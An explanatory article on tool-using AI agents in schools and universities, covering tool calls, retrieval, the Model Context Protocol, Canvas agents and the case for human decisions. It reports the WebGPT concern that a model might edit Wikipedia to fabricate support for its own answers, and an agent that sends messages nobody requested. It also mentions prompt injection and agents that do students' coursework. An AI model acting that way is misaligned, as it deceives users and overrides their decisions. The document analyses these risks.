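# Tool-using language models in education and the delegation of authority to AI agents

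## How a model that calls tools differs from a chat model that works alone

A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next, using patterns from a very large body of writing. In the simplest setup, a chat model, a person types a question and the model writes a reply. Since the early 2020s, developers have also connected language models to other software so they can query a search engine, look up a course catalogue, open a transcript or submit a form. Each of these connections is called a tool. An agent is a language model that makes a series of tool calls towards a goal, choosing each step based on the results of the last.

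Schools and universities keep much of their working information in two systems. The learning management system, such as Canvas or Moodle, holds courses, assignments, messages and marks. The student information system holds the official record of enrolment, grades, transcripts and fees. An agent with read access to these systems can view their data, and one with write access can change the data or send something out, so it can alter a student's grade, place or bill. People who work in and around education disagree about how much access an institution should permit, largely because they disagree about how accurate agents are, whether limits on access hold, how many errors human review catches, and who is responsible for a mistake.

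### What a chat model knows on its own

A standalone chat model answers only from its training and the text of the conversation. It stores what it learned in training in its weights, a very large set of numbers. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, called this store parametric memory and described its weaknesses. Developers cannot easily extend or revise it, nobody can readily trace an answer back to a source, and the model sometimes produces fluent falsehoods, called hallucinations. The stored knowledge also stops at the date when the training text ends.

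For many tasks, these differences matter little. *How tool use works*, a guide for programmers from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, lists summarising, translating and answering general-knowledge questions as tasks that need no tool. A teacher who wants a reading passage in simpler English doesn't need a database connection. A user can also supply missing facts in the conversation. If a student pastes a prerequisite rule into the chat, the model can use it for the rest of that conversation.

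Questions about the current state of a particular institution are harder. Suppose a student asks whether she may take organic chemistry next term. Chemistry departments commonly require general chemistry first, so a standalone chat model will probably give that answer, which may well be right. But it is a guess, because the model has no access to her university's current rule, the timetable or her grades, and she can't tell from a confident reply whether it fits her case. She can check the catalogue herself, though, and the reply has no effect until she acts on it.

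A model working alone also cannot act on its answers. Lambert, in *Basics of LLM Tool Use and The Road to Today's Agents*, a lecture from a course on training language models, compares two requests. The first asks who the president is today. A model relying on its weights may get this wrong, but a single search would settle it. The second asks the model to move a folder of research papers and rename them by date, which it cannot do without tools. Granados (2026), writing for the Agentic AI Foundation, describes the same limitation from the user's perspective. The model lists steps, the user carries them out one by one, and the model infers whatever it cannot see, sometimes leading the user to spend hours on the wrong approach.

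### The tool-call loop

A tool call is a structured request within the text a model writes. An ordinary program around the model checks the request, carries it out and returns a response. According to Anthropic's guide, "The model never runs anything on its own." Developers call this program an orchestrator or, together with its permissions and memory, a harness.

The loop starts when the program gives the model the student's question and a list of available tools. Each entry has a name, an explanation in ordinary language and a schema, which formally specifies the values the tool needs and their format. These descriptions take up room in the text that the model processes. OpenAI's guide *Function calling* recommends starting with fewer than twenty tools, because accuracy tends to be higher with a small set. It also suggests checking whether an intern could use each tool correctly given only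 its description.

If answering the question requires a tool, the model writes a request. Suppose the university offers a tool named `search_catalogue`. The invented request below shows only the main fields and follows the format in the Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of a widely used standard for connecting models to software.

```json
{
  "id": 7,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
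    "name": "search_catalogue",
    "arguments": {
      "course": "organic chemistry",
      "term": "spring 2027"
    }
  }
}
```

The catalogue software runs the search and returns a result with the same number, so that the program can match answer to request:

```json
{
  "id": 7,
  "result": {
    "content": [{
      "type": "text",
      "text": "CHEM 210, Organic Chemistry I. Requires CHEM 102 with grade C or better. 14 places free."
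    }],
    "isError": false
  }
}
```

Between these two blocks, the surrounding software should check whether the tool exists, whether the arguments fit the schema, and whether this user may make this query. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about language models, relays a case from July 2026 in which newer Claude models added invented fields to file-editing requests. The edit was usually correct, but the program rejected the request and prompted the model to retry. The Model Context Protocol distinguishes errors in the form of a call, such as naming a tool that does not exist, from errors in carrying out a valid one, such as a departure date in the past. Programs should pass the second kind back to the model, which can often correct the value and retry.

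A schema check cannot catch a wrong value in a well-formed request. If the model had written "spring 2026" in the example, the request would have passed and the answer would have been a year out of date. One defence is to leave the model fewer values to fill in. OpenAI advises programmers not to have the model supply any value their code already has. In its example of a refund tool, the code should attach the order number. Similarly, a university's program can take the student's ID number from her login and attach it to every query, so that the model cannot enter someone else's.

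The program then adds the result to the conversation and sends it all back to the model, whose next output may be a reply to the student or another tool call. In Lambert's version, the loop takes about a dozen lines of code and runs until the model replies without calling a tool. Some tools loop without the user seeing each step. For example, the web search that Anthropic runs on its own servers can make several searches for one question, up to a fixed cap, before returning anything.

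An agent's sequence of calls isn't fixed in advance. If a result mentions a prerequisite, the agent may search for that prerequisite and then for the exemption policy. This makes an agent more flexible than a conventional script but harder to test, because similar questions from two students may lead to different sequences of calls. Jiang, Lu and colleagues (2025) draw the same contrast for teaching in *Agentic Workflow for Education*. In a chat, the teacher must prompt each step, while an agent could assemble a quiz by writing, solving and checking questions in stages. Their paper is mostly conceptual. Its evidence is that generated test items did not differ significantly from human-written ones on two measures of quality, which does not show that they were equally good.

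### Retrieval, search and the origins of tool use

The simplest thing a tool can add is a document. Retrieval means finding passages relevant to a question and placing them in front of the model before it answers, and an answer based on those passages instead of on the model's memory has grounding. Lewis and colleagues gave the technique its usual name, retrieval-augmented generation, in 2020. They cut Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words and trained one network to find passages and another to write answers from them. Both questions and passages became lists of numbers, and a passage scored highly if its list lined up with the question's. The system then weighed the possible answers as follows, where x is the question, z a retrieved passage, y an answer, and the sum runs over the handful of passages with the highest scores:

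p(y | x) ≈ Σ p(z | x) · p(y | x, z)

A model that retrieves passages treats an answer as probable if the passages that support it match the question well. When human judges compared 452 pairs of quiz questions written with and without retrieval, they found the retrieval version more factual in 42.7 percent of pairs and the other version more factual in 7.1 percent.

The most relevant experiment for a university tested whether changing a system's documents would update its answers. The researchers listed 82 world leaders whose posts had changed hands between December 2016 and December 2018, and asked the system who held each post, using a copy of Wikipedia from one date or the other. With the copy that matched the year, it got 70 percent right for 2016 and 68 percent for 2018. With the wrong copy, the figures fell to 12 and 4 percent. Swapping the documents changed the system's answers without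 retraining. An institution can therefore keep a model current by updating its documents, but a model that draws on last year's handbook will answer with last year's rules. The model also still uses what it stored in training. On one set of questions, it got 11.8 percent right even though none of the retrieved passages contained the correct answer.

In that design a retrieval step ran automatically for every question. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) had the model control the searches. They gave a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 a text-only web browser with commands to run a search, follow a link, scroll, find a phrase, quote a passage and stop. They trained it on about 6,000 recordings of people using the same browser and about 21,500 human judgements comparing pairs of answers. Evaluators preferred the best version's answers to those of the human demonstrators 56 percent of the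 time, and to the top-voted answers on the discussion site Reddit 69 percent of the time. These preferences are related to accuracy but don't measure it. On a separate set of questions built around common misconceptions, 75 percent of its answers were true, which was better than GPT-3 without a browser but worse than people.

The WebGPT paper also warns that citations can mislead readers. References make an answer look more authoritative, and people already tend to accept a machine's suggestions without checking them properly, which is known as automation bias. Training can make this worse because it rewards references that evaluators find convincing, whether or not they reflect the evidence fairly.

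Two later papers, both summarised by Lambert, supplied much of the rest. ReAct, from October 2022, joined two separate lines of research, one on getting models to reason in writing and the other on getting them to act. It had a model alternate between reasoning and acting in a single stream of text, so that its reasoning could guide the next action and the result of that action could correct the reasoning. Toolformer, from 2023, showed that a model could learn to use tools without human demonstrations. The researchers had the model insert possible calls to a calculator, a calendar, search engines and other tools into its own training text. They ran the calls, kept those whose results made the following words easier to predict, and trained the model further on the text containing them.

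According to Lambert, every modern agent now follows ReAct's pattern of alternating between reasoning and action. Developers also train models directly to use tools, much of it through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks in simulated environments and training strengthens whatever worked. For Kimi K3, a Chinese model from July 2026, these environments included mock email and office accounts, where a single attempt could run to thousands of tool calls. Lambert notes that the same model behaves very differently in different harnesses, the programs that surround the model, so a test result from one product may not carry over to a university's own installation.

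For the student with the chemistry question, search lets the model use her own university's published rule instead of guessing from universities in general. She needs CHEM 102 with a grade of C or better, and 14 places are free. Search can also introduce new mistakes. It may find an old catalogue or another campus's page, or the model may paraphrase "C or better" as "a pass". Nakano and colleagues found that WebGPT's remaining errors were typically like this last one, made in restating or combining sources. Search gives the model little added power, since it can only send queries and read the results. But reading still carries a risk, because a web page may contain text that an agent wrongly treats as an instruction, which security researchers call prompt injection.

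### From the catalogue to the student's record

The model cannot tell from the public rule alone whether the student meets it. With read access to the student information system, it can fetch her transcript, which shows, say, a B in CHEM 102, and then answer for her case rather than for students in general.

A model that looks up a student's records can also make errors about her in particular. It may retrieve the transcript of another student with the same name, or mistake a mid-term grade for a final one. If she took general chemistry at another college, the credit may be listed under a different code, and the model may tell her she lacks a course she has passed. A waiver her adviser agreed to by email may not be in any database. A clerk would also make some of these mistakes. Others occur because the record lacks information that people at the university know, and the model can't correct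 these by reading the record more skillfully.

Read-only access to a student's transcript does not let a model change the record, but it can still cause harm because the model can disclose what it reads. Once the transcript is in the conversation, the model can repeat it or, if another tool lets it send messages, send it to someone else, and such a disclosure is hard to undo.

In the last set-up, the agent has a tool that enrols students. It searches the catalogue, checks the transcript, confirms that the student meets the condition and submits the enrolment, and the registration system returns a confirmation. The student gets her place without filling in a form. The agent also learns things it could only discover by trying to enrol her, such as that an unpaid fee blocks registration or that the course clashes with a laboratory session.

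If the agent misreads the student's request, the error now goes into the official record, whereas at an earlier stage it would only have produced a bad sentence. The agent might pick the wrong section, or drop a course that clashes to make room. If the registration system is slow and no confirmation arrives, the agent might repeat the request and enrol her twice. The enrolment may also change her fees or take the last place from a student who would have registered later. Enrolling her at all is an error that none of the earlier set-ups allowed, because she asked only whether she may take the course.

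Nakano and colleagues considered the risks of write access when they built WebGPT, whose browser could only send searches and follow existing links. They pointed out that a model with access to web forms could edit Wikipedia to create a reliable-looking reference for its own answer, and that training might reinforce this behavior if the model ever stumbled on it. They judged the risk from WebGPT very low because of its restricted browser and the model's modest abilities, but they argued that the burden of proving safety should grow with the capability of the models. Agents with write access have since become ordinary products.

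### The Model Context Protocol

The agent in the example uses a catalogue, a transcript store and a registration system. If every AI application needed its own custom link to every such system, the work would multiply quickly. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in November 2024, removes most of that work. The owner of a system sets up a small program, called a server, that connects to it, and any application that follows the standard can then use the server's tools. A university could write one server for its student information system and later switch language model suppliers without rewriting the server.

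An application first requests a list of tools from the server, then calls them in the format of the example above. The Model Context Protocol allows a server to limit this list to the tools the caller has permission to use, so a student's login might return `search_catalogue` and `read_my_transcript`, while a registrar's would also return `enrol_student`. This is more reliable than showing the model every tool and instructing it not to use some of them.

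Adoption has been fast. When the current version of the protocol came out in July 2026, the Model Context Protocol (2026) project counted close to half a billion monthly downloads of its main software kits. According to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026), Claude's public directory had more than 950 servers. The same announcement says an administrator can authorise a connection once for everyone in chosen groups, who then have it from their first login. At a large institution, one decision in an IT office can thus give thousands of staff or students access to a tool, and most of them will have had no part in that decision.

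The standard lets a server label a tool as read-only, as destructive, as safe to repeat with the same values, or as reaching outside a closed system. If a tool has no labels, applications should assume that it can make changes, that the changes may be destructive and that repeating a call is unsafe. An application might let a read-only catalogue search run freely but ask for confirmation before an enrolment. The labels are only hints, however. The Model Context Protocol (2026) maintainers warned in a March post that a dishonest server can mark a tool read-only and delete files anyway. They also found that many servers carry no labels and that applications vary in how strictly they apply the cautious defaults. They advised anyone who needs a guarantee to get it from network controls or from isolating the software.

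The Model Context Protocol specification requires servers to validate inputs and control access, but it says only that a person "should" be able to refuse a tool call, so an application can leave that out and still conform. The July 2026 version makes approval easier to build because a tool can now pause during a call, ask the user for confirmation or a missing detail, and continue once it has the answer. Before Willison's database assistant writes anything, it shows the user the exact database command, the values and the permissions involved, with buttons to approve or refuse. It also has a setting that approves everything automatically. According to the protocol's maintainers, developers of autonomous agents tend to treat confirmations as friction, while large organisations ask for more labels and finer control.

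### Capability and authority

When a chat model gives a wrong answer, someone may catch the mistake before anyone acts on it. A student wrongly told that she may take organic chemistry still has to register, and she, her adviser or the registration system may notice the error before then. But if the model wrongly tells her that she is not eligible, she may believe it and miss the deadline, a loss as real as any that an agent could cause. When an agent wrongly enrols her, the action has already happened by the time anyone hears of it. People may or may not be able to find and undo it, and undoing the enrolment may not recover her place in a course she dropped.

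The other distinction is between capability, which is what an agent can do, and authority, which is what someone entitled to give permission has allowed it to do. In its overview of a course unit on tool-using systems, Aalto University warns that discussions of agents become confusing when people mix the two. A model may be able to propose a tool call, but the program around it determines which tools exist, what permissions they carry, which values it will accept and whether a person must confirm, so a very capable system can work within very narrow limits.

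Connecting a tool gives a model the ability to act, which is easy to mistake for permission. When a university links an agent to its registration system, the agent can enrol any student its credentials cover. People still have to decide whether it may do so on its own initiative, for which students, up to what date, and whether an adviser must agree first. They may decide badly or not at all. If they do not decide, the software's permissions become the policy by default, and these are often broader than anyone would have chosen deliberately.

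The university decides whether an agent may submit enrolments and within what limits, and the student decides whether it may submit hers. Her question about organic chemistry gave the agent a reason to look up the rule and perhaps to open her transcript, but the agent would need her consent to enrol her.

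## What agents are connected to in schools and universities, and in whose name they act

The agent in the chemistry example worked with a university's course catalogue and student records. Schools and universities can connect agents to four kinds of system, which differ in what they hold, who is responsible for that content and how much of it an agent could change.

| System | What it holds | Who is responsible | What read access allows | What write access allows |
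|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | Public pages of every quality | Whoever publishes each page | Searching, reading and quoting | Nothing through search alone, though a browser can also fill in forms |
| Research and curriculum databases | Descriptions of studies, some full texts, teaching standards | Government agencies, publishers and libraries | Finding studies, matching a lesson to a standard | Usually only saved lists and loan requests |
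| Learning management system | Course materials, submitted work, messages, marks | The institution, with each teacher responsible for a course | Seeing who has not handed in work | Moving deadlines, messaging a class, entering marks |
| Student information system | Enrolment, final grades, transcripts, fees | The registrar, or a school district's central office | Checking a prerequisite or an unpaid fee | Enrolling a student, changing a grade or a charge |

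A search engine covers the widest range of material, but nobody at the institution has checked what it finds. Research databases are narrower and better maintained. ERIC, the US Department of Education's index of education research, covers journal articles and reports, usually with an abstract and sometimes the full text. A university library's index covers the books and articles the library owns or pays for. Other databases list teaching standards, the official statements of what pupils should learn in each subject and year. An agent can use these to find studies on teaching fractions or suggest which standard a lesson meets. It may still pick the wrong standard, or describe a study after reading only the abstract.

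Learning management systems hold a good deal of private information. When an intruder broke into Canvas in spring 2026, its owner, Instructure, said the breach appeared to involve names, email addresses, student ID numbers and messages, but no passwords, birth dates or financial information, according to OPB's *Canvas is back online, but questions — and final exam disruptions — linger* (2026). The messages may be the most sensitive of these, because students write to their teachers about illness, disability and trouble at home. An agent with access to a teacher's inbox can also read those messages.

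Changes in a student information system can have effects beyond the record. Dropping a course, for example, can take a student below full-time enrolment and reduce her financial aid. Some automation in these offices predates the current interest in agents. The Illinois Institute of Technology automated its processing of incoming transcripts in 2023, according to the Center for Digital Education's *AI Agents in Education*. In the same article, Nicole Engelbert of Oracle, which sells student record systems, describes agents that draft course schedules, test routes to a degree and pass the options to a human adviser. An agent can do this with read access to the record and leave enrolment to the adviser or the student.

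### IgniteAI Agent in Canvas

Instructure's IgniteAI Agent is a chat window built into Canvas. The company opened it to administrators in January 2026 and to instructors in March. According to Instructure's *IgniteAI Agent Release Notes 2026-03-11* (2026), the agent uses more than 500 Canvas APIs (application programming interfaces), which let other programs make requests to Canvas, such as listing the students in a course. This is the seller's figure, and it measures how much of Canvas the agent can reach, not how reliably it works.

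According to Instructure's *Announcing IgniteAI Agent Availability for Admins*, IgniteAI Agent can look up students' progress, submissions and grades. It can create assignments, quizzes, pages and discussions, put students into groups, and change due dates for a class or one student. It can also post announcements and draft and send messages to students.

Some of IgniteAI Agent's limits are deliberate. According to Instructure's *What IgniteAI Agent Can't Do*, the agent will not change marks in the Gradebook or take any action that its user could not take. It also cannot read uploaded files or the web, work with other companies' tools, or carry out a multi-step job across a large set of courses in one request, because Instructure has yet to build those features. Instructure's *IgniteAI Agent Now Available for EMEA and ANZ Customers* names the agent's language model as Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2,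 which Anthropic released in October 2024 and which was fairly old for 2026. It adds that Instructure had tested the agent only in English.

To extend one student's deadline by hand, an instructor opens the assignment, adds a second set of dates, enters the student's name and saves the change, according to the University of Illinois' *Canvas@Illinois* (2026). With the agent, she types a request such as "grant this student an extension" and names the student, the assignment and the new date. The agent needs read access to find the right student and assignment before it can prepare the change.

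Canvas then shows her a draft of the action and where it will happen, with buttons to approve or reject it. If the change would replace existing content, Canvas shows a second warning, and she must choose between cancelling and overwriting. After she approves, the agent makes the change and shows a summary of what it did. Instructure introduced this version of the screen in late March, according to its *IgniteAI Agent Release Notes 2026-03-23* (2026).

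The agent may also do more than change the date. Ryan Lufkin, a vice president at Instructure, told the Center for Digital Education that it creates a reminder that goes to the student the day before the new deadline, and reminds the instructor to grade that assignment separately. Both additions are sensible, but the instructor requested neither, and one is a message to a student. She can check the name and the date in the draft, but it won't show anything the agent never looked up, such as her plan to publish the answers the day before the new deadline.

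A short request can also affect many people at once. Instructure's *How to Write a Great Prompt for IgniteAI Agent* includes a sample prompt for extending every due date in a module by three days. Another, for finding out which students have not submitted an assignment, needs only read access.

An administrator must switch the agent on before anyone at an institution can use it, and a separate switch opens it to teachers. Administrators can restrict it to certain roles or individuals, and instructors who do not want it can hide the button. Instructure says the agent is available only to people with an administrator, teacher or course designer role, which excludes students.

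### An open-source connector for Canvas

Teachers and students can also connect their own AI applications to Canvas. Vishal Sachdev's Canvas MCP Server, a free program, does this through the Model Context Protocol. Its page in the PyPI software library, *Canvas MCP Server*, listed 88 tools in May 2026, and its entry in Glama's connector directory, also titled *Canvas MCP Server*, listed up to 128 by November. A student can use it to ask what is due this week. A teacher can use it to message everyone who has not submitted an assignment, delete a module or grade a whole class.

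The bulk grading tool takes a list of students, each with a grade or rubric scores and an optional comment. It enters these in Canvas, by default up to five at a time, without checking whether the grades are right. The project's PyPI page includes a sample script that gives 100 points and the comment "Great work!" to every student who attached a notebook file. The sample is meant to show programmers the format, but a carelessly written script like it would enter real grades just as quickly.

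A trial-run mode lets a teacher check the grades without entering them. Canvas MCP's *Bulk Grading Example* recommends always using it first, but Glama's *bulk_grade_submissions* lists the mode as off by default, so an agent that omits the setting will enter the grades.

Instructure's own agent will not change marks in the Gradebook, but this connector lets an agent mark a whole class on the same platform with the same teacher's permissions. A university that relies on the limits on Instructure's agent has therefore not limited the other agents its teachers may use.

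The connector can also replace students' names with codes before their data reaches the AI application. According to the May page, the program anonymised all student data and offered "complete FERPA compliance" (FERPA is the US law on the privacy of student records). The more cautious November documentation describes anonymisation as optional and limited to supported fields, and says that compliance depends on the institution's policy, the settings and the AI provider. Replacing names would also do little to protect the privacy of a student whose essay describes her family and her home town.

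Sachdev's project tightened other controls during the year. All of its delete tools now require confirmation, and a copy running on a shared server is read-only unless its operator allows specific changes. The project also shut down a public server that it had recommended to students in May. According to Glama, a public server without access control was unsafe because it would have let outsiders use the connector's tool for running code.

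### Questions about institutional data at Carnegie Mellon

Universities are also trying agents on their own statistics. Zheng and Hoolsema (2026), who lead the work on institutional data at Carnegie Mellon University, describe a pilot there in *Agentic AI Development in Higher Education and Implications for Institutional Research*. Their application lets people ask questions about the university's data in ordinary language. A dean can ask how many international students the university has had in the last ten years and get an answer without waiting for an analyst.

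The dean's question is ambiguous. "International" might refer to citizenship or visa status, and she might want the number of different people or the enrolment for each year. An analyst would probably ask which she meant. Zheng and Hoolsema recognise the problem and argue that institutions should agree on definitions before setting up any agent workflow. They call the pilot successful but give no figures for its accuracy or use.

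A tool of this kind needs only read access, and a well-designed one can give the dean a total without showing her any student's record. Zheng and Hoolsema also sketch a far more intrusive system. It would track class attendance, library visits, meal-plan use and recreation, alert an adviser when a student's participation dropped, and book a meeting in the adviser's calendar. They present it as a possibility and say it would take years of data to build.

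### How far adoption had gone

The people building and testing agents in education mostly described 2026 as an early stage. Zheng and Hoolsema wrote that many of the ideas behind agentic systems were "still in the early stages of implementation". Engelbert, who has an interest in selling such systems, told the Center for Digital Education, "We are in the earliest days," and advised being sceptical of anyone who said agents were widespread.

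Instructure said in March that administrators at hundreds of institutions had used its agent since January, and it said in a press release that more than 30,000 educators were using it. Neither figure shows how often people used the agent or what they did with it. In its launch announcement, Instructure (2026) quoted one early user, Brandon Mitchell of Hinds Community College, who described building modules, designing pages and fixing accessibility problems. These tasks all involve course materials, where mistakes are usually easy to see and correct.

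Data on other companies' tools in Canvas suggest that few people had AI built into their courses. *Higher Ed's AI Integration Overhyped, New Data Shows* (Palmer, 2026) reports Instructure's analysis of the external tools that 19.5 million users in US higher education accessed through Canvas between September 2025 and April 2026. Google's Gemini, the most widely used dedicated AI tool, reached 87,788 of them, or fewer than one in 200, while the publisher McGraw Hill's tool reached 11.4 million. The figures exclude Instructure's own agent and chatbots used in a separate window, so they are a poor measure of how much students and teachers use AI overall. Lufkin told Palmer that institutions were signing campus-wide deals for AI products but had not yet embedded them in courses.

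Individual universities were cautious too. The University of Colorado Boulder tried out six of Instructure's other AI features in spring 2026, with about 50 participants. The university's *Canvas IgniteAI Feature Preview* concluded from limited survey feedback that none meaningfully changed how staff experienced Canvas. Ithaca College's *Canvas' IgniteAI Features and Nutrition Facts* lists the agent as unavailable to instructors.

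Price probably slowed adoption as well. In April Instructure (2026) placed the agent in the highest of three new versions of Canvas. Free access for US institutions ended on 31 July, and Stevens Institute of Technology took the basic version, which does not include the agent, according to the institute's *Canvas IgniteAI*.

### The institution, the teacher and the student

An agent's principal is the person or institution in whose name it acts. In education this can be the institution, a teacher or a student, and each has authority over different things. A university may decide who is enrolled and what they owe. A teacher may set deadlines and marks, but only in her own courses and within the university's rules. A student may register for courses, ask to see her record and submit her own work. US law gives parents most of the rights over a schoolchild's record.

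An agent often handles information about people other than its principal. When a teacher's agent extends a deadline, it acts for the teacher but changes a student's obligations. If the student has her own agent, it might write the request that the teacher's agent grants, and the two agents would be working for people with different interests.

Software identifies the person an agent acts for by a login or an access token, which is a long code that lets a program act as a particular user. With either one, the agent usually inherits all of that person's permissions. An agent extending one student's deadline needs only to change one date, but a teacher's token would normally also let it read every submission in her courses, message all her students and enter marks. The program around the model can restrict the agent to fewer of these permissions.

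Instructure's agent stays within its user's permissions, which the company presents as a safeguard. This rule stops one teacher's agent from opening another teacher's course, but it gives much less protection when the user is an administrator, whose permissions may cover the whole institution. Although administrators' agents can reach the most, Instructure released the agent to administrators first because they set policy and could plan wider access.

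Institutions have some control over access tokens. At the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, staff and students must request one from the IT department, and since August 2026 new tokens have expired after 30 days, according to Glama. After the breach in the spring, Instructure cancelled access tokens and restricted how new ones could be created, TechInformed reported. Until its token expires, an agent can still do everything the token allows.

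### Agents that students run

A student can give an agent access to Canvas without the university deciding to allow it. In February 2026 a start-up called Companion advertised Einstein, an agent that would do a student's coursework by logging in to Canvas, attending lectures, writing papers, taking tests and joining discussions, according to 404 Media's *What’s the Point of School When AI Can Do Your Homework?*. Companion took Einstein offline on 26 February, within days of the launch. Its chief executive, Advait Paliwal, told Times Higher Education that the company had received a legal demand over the use of the name Einstein (*Strange case of ‘Einstein AI’ spotlights chatbot concerns*, 2026).

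These descriptions of Einstein came from the people selling it, and there is good reason to doubt them. Watkins, in *Einstein & The Rise of Nuisance Tech*, could not tell whether it was a hoax, a failed launch or theatre. He thought it was probably a thin layer over OpenClaw, an open-source agent he described as insecure and often erratic. In The Tulane Hullabaloo's *AI bot that submits homework for students starts an arms race*, Nicholas Mattei, a computer scientist at Tulane University, also wondered whether the product was real.

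Watkins expected more trouble from agentic browsers, which are easier to use. These browsers have a built-in agent that can click, type and submit forms on any site where the user is logged in. In *The time to reckon with AI agents in digital learning spaces*, Mills, who teaches English at the College of Marin, tested one of them, Perplexity's Comet, in a free Canvas account with no connection to her college or to real students. Comet began completing quizzes right away. Mills gave no scores, so her test shows that the browser would do the task but not how well. She also reports that another educator, Tim Mousel, had posted a video of an agent completing a whole Canvas course. OpenAI's Atlas browser has a similar agent mode, which Mills did not test.

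An agentic browser needs no connector or administrator's permission, because it uses the same pages and login as the student. Its clicks in Canvas look much like the student's. Handing over a password can also expose far more than coursework, because students' university logins open their email and financial aid accounts, as Damien Williams of the University of North Carolina pointed out to Times Higher Education.

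A student's login allows her to submit assignments, so an agent using it can submit them too. But an assignment is meant to show what she can do, and her right to hand in her own work does not include a right to have an agent do it for her. Mills called this academic fraud when she spoke to 404 Media, and she and other members of a Modern Language Association task force want institutions to be able to block such agents. The same agent could also do tasks that a student is free to delegate, such as collecting the week's deadlines from five courses.

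## The case for agents that look up and draft while people decide

The most cautious of the three main positions on agents in education is that, across the whole institution, agents may search, summarise and draft, but a person should make every consequential decision, meaning any decision that changes a student's grade, place, money, record, support or standing. Some of the arguments for this position would weaken as agents became more accurate, but others would hold even for an agent that never made a mistake.

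| Decision | What an agent may prepare | What a person decides |
|---|---|---|
| Grades | A check for marks that look inconsistent, or draft comments | The mark |
| Admission | A summary of the application, with any gaps | Whether to offer a place |
| Discipline | A timeline of submissions and messages | Whether the student broke a rule, and the penalty |
| Financial aid | A list of missing documents and an estimate | The award, and any exception to the usual rules |
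| Special-education support | A digest of assessments and past support | What help the child receives |
| Child-protection reports | The school's procedure and a log of earlier concerns | Whether to report a concern |

Child protection is the clearest example of why people keep these decisions for themselves. A mistaken report can put a family under investigation, a missed one can leave a child in danger, and neither error is easy to repair.

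The position also requires people to do more than approve what the software recommends. *Principles of AI use in marking* (Williamson, 2026), a working paper for England's exams regulator, relays an argument from legal research that software is the real decision-maker whenever a person automatically approves its output. On that view, an admissions officer decides very little if she approves 300 recommendations in an afternoon because her manager told her to. To decide, she needs access to the evidence, enough time to consider it and the freedom to refuse.

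### Who holds this position

Ofqual, the exam regulator, told exam boards in September 2023 that using AI as the sole marker of students' work breaks its rules, and it repeated this in a policy paper (Ofqual, 2024). The rules require human judgement in marking, and Ofqual also thought that bias, inaccuracy and a lack of transparency could make results unfair. Gateway Qualifications' *AI not permitted as the sole marker of learners' work* traces the ban to Ofqual's definition of an assessor, which begins "A person". The ban also covers work that schools and colleges mark themselves. According to BATOD's *Update to Ofqual's approach to regulating the use of artificial intelligence*, Ofqual described its regulatory approach as unchanged when it updated its policy in July 2026.

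Ofqual does not object to AI in supporting roles. In its *Using AI in marking* (2026), two staff members call AI promising for checking human marking and training new markers, but "nowhere near ready to take over high stakes marking".

Other institutions also limit AI's role in decisions. Singapore Management University's *AI-Assisted Grading* leaves final decisions on summative assessments, the ones that count towards a result, to the instructor, but allows limited use of AI for feedback on drafts and practice exercises. In April 2026, Ofqual advised exam boards to treat detection software's output as evidence but never as the sole basis for a finding of malpractice, according to Digital Watch's *England's Ofqual advises awarding bodies on AI risks in qualifications*. A proposal at the University of Missouri, which Mondelli (2026) presents, goes further and would exclude AI detector reports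 from misconduct proceedings. Its drafters estimated that false positives would otherwise lead to hundreds of wrongful accusations a year.

UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education and culture, takes a narrower view. Its member states agreed in the 2021 *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* that a human should make the final decision when its effects are irreversible or hard to reverse. This leaves room for software to make decisions that people can easily undo. The National Education Association, the largest teachers' union in the United States, adopted a policy in 2024 against basing high-stakes decisions on AI analyses alone. University teachers have focused more on who writes the rules. In *Artificial Intelligence and Academic Professions*, a committee of the American Association of University Professors starts from the premise that faculty members are best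 placed to shape policy on educational technology.

The University of Kansas comes close to reserving decisions for people but does not require it. In *AI Agents*, a June 2026 advisory, its council on AI privacy and risk warns that using agents to automate advising, admissions, grading, human resources or finance "presents significant institutional risk", because an agent can carry out a mistake, such as changing a grade, before anyone can intervene. The council tells staff to give agents the minimum access a task needs and to keep them out of active sessions in clinical, personnel, finance and research systems. But it does not forbid departments from automating the functions it warns about. It says they should choose the agent's sources carefully and put the plan through a documented review first. The advisory itself would not stop an admissions office that passed such a review from letting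 an agent reject applicants.

### Reasons that a student can question

A student who gets 54 for an essay may want to know why it was not 60. Sky News' *'Cause for anxiety' over AI being used by students to cheat* (2026) reports that Ian Bauckham, Ofqual's chief regulator, told MPs that students taking important exams should be able to ask such questions. He added that appeals would be "complex and difficult" to run if AI had been the primary marker.

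A language model can give a reason for any mark, and often a good one. But Williamson explains that a model's stated reasoning does not necessarily reflect how it reached its answer, and also notes that people cannot give complete and faithful accounts of their own decisions. If the argument required markers to explain their own decisions accurately, it would rule out human marking too.

A better version of the argument is that a marker who gives a reason can be held to it. If she says that an essay lost marks for ignoring contrary evidence, she commits herself to marking down the next essay with the same fault. If the student shows her that the contrary evidence is on page three, she must raise the mark or find a better reason, and a colleague can insist that she does. A model might also raise the mark when the student objects, but a person at the university would still have to judge whether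 the objection was sound or the model had merely given way.

This version also does not rely on Ofqual's claim that language models lack real understanding. Much of the research Williamson cites for that claim dates from 2021 to 2025, and models have improved greatly since.

The argument does not apply to all marking. In a multiple-choice test, the academic judgement goes into writing the questions and the answer key, and any machine that can read the answers can do the rest. Ofqual does not count computer marking from a fixed key as AI. Under this argument, an agent can also write the first draft of a teacher's comments, as long as she has read the essay and can defend the mark.

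### What a teacher knows about a student

The Modern Language Association (MLA), the main US association for scholars of language and literature, bases part of its case on the relationship between teacher and student. In its statement on assessment, MLA (2026) objects that automated systems cannot draw on such a relationship to adjust feedback when applying the criteria rigidly would be unfair or would not help the student learn. A teacher may know that a student who writes two cautious pages has just started writing in English, or that one whose work has collapsed is looking after a sick parent. These two students could need different comments on the same essay.

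This argument is strong for feedback, advising, discipline and support, but weak for public examinations. Williamson notes that Ofqual's rules require examiners to apply the criteria consistently whoever the student is. An examiner would break these rules if she adjusted a mark because she knew the candidate. A school therefore cannot use the same reason to defend having people mark final exams and having people advise students.

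An institution could also try to give an agent the missing knowledge by connecting it to more records and messages. That might improve its advice, but it would mean recording what students now tell one trusted adult, and some students would stop telling anyone.

### England's A-level grades in 2020

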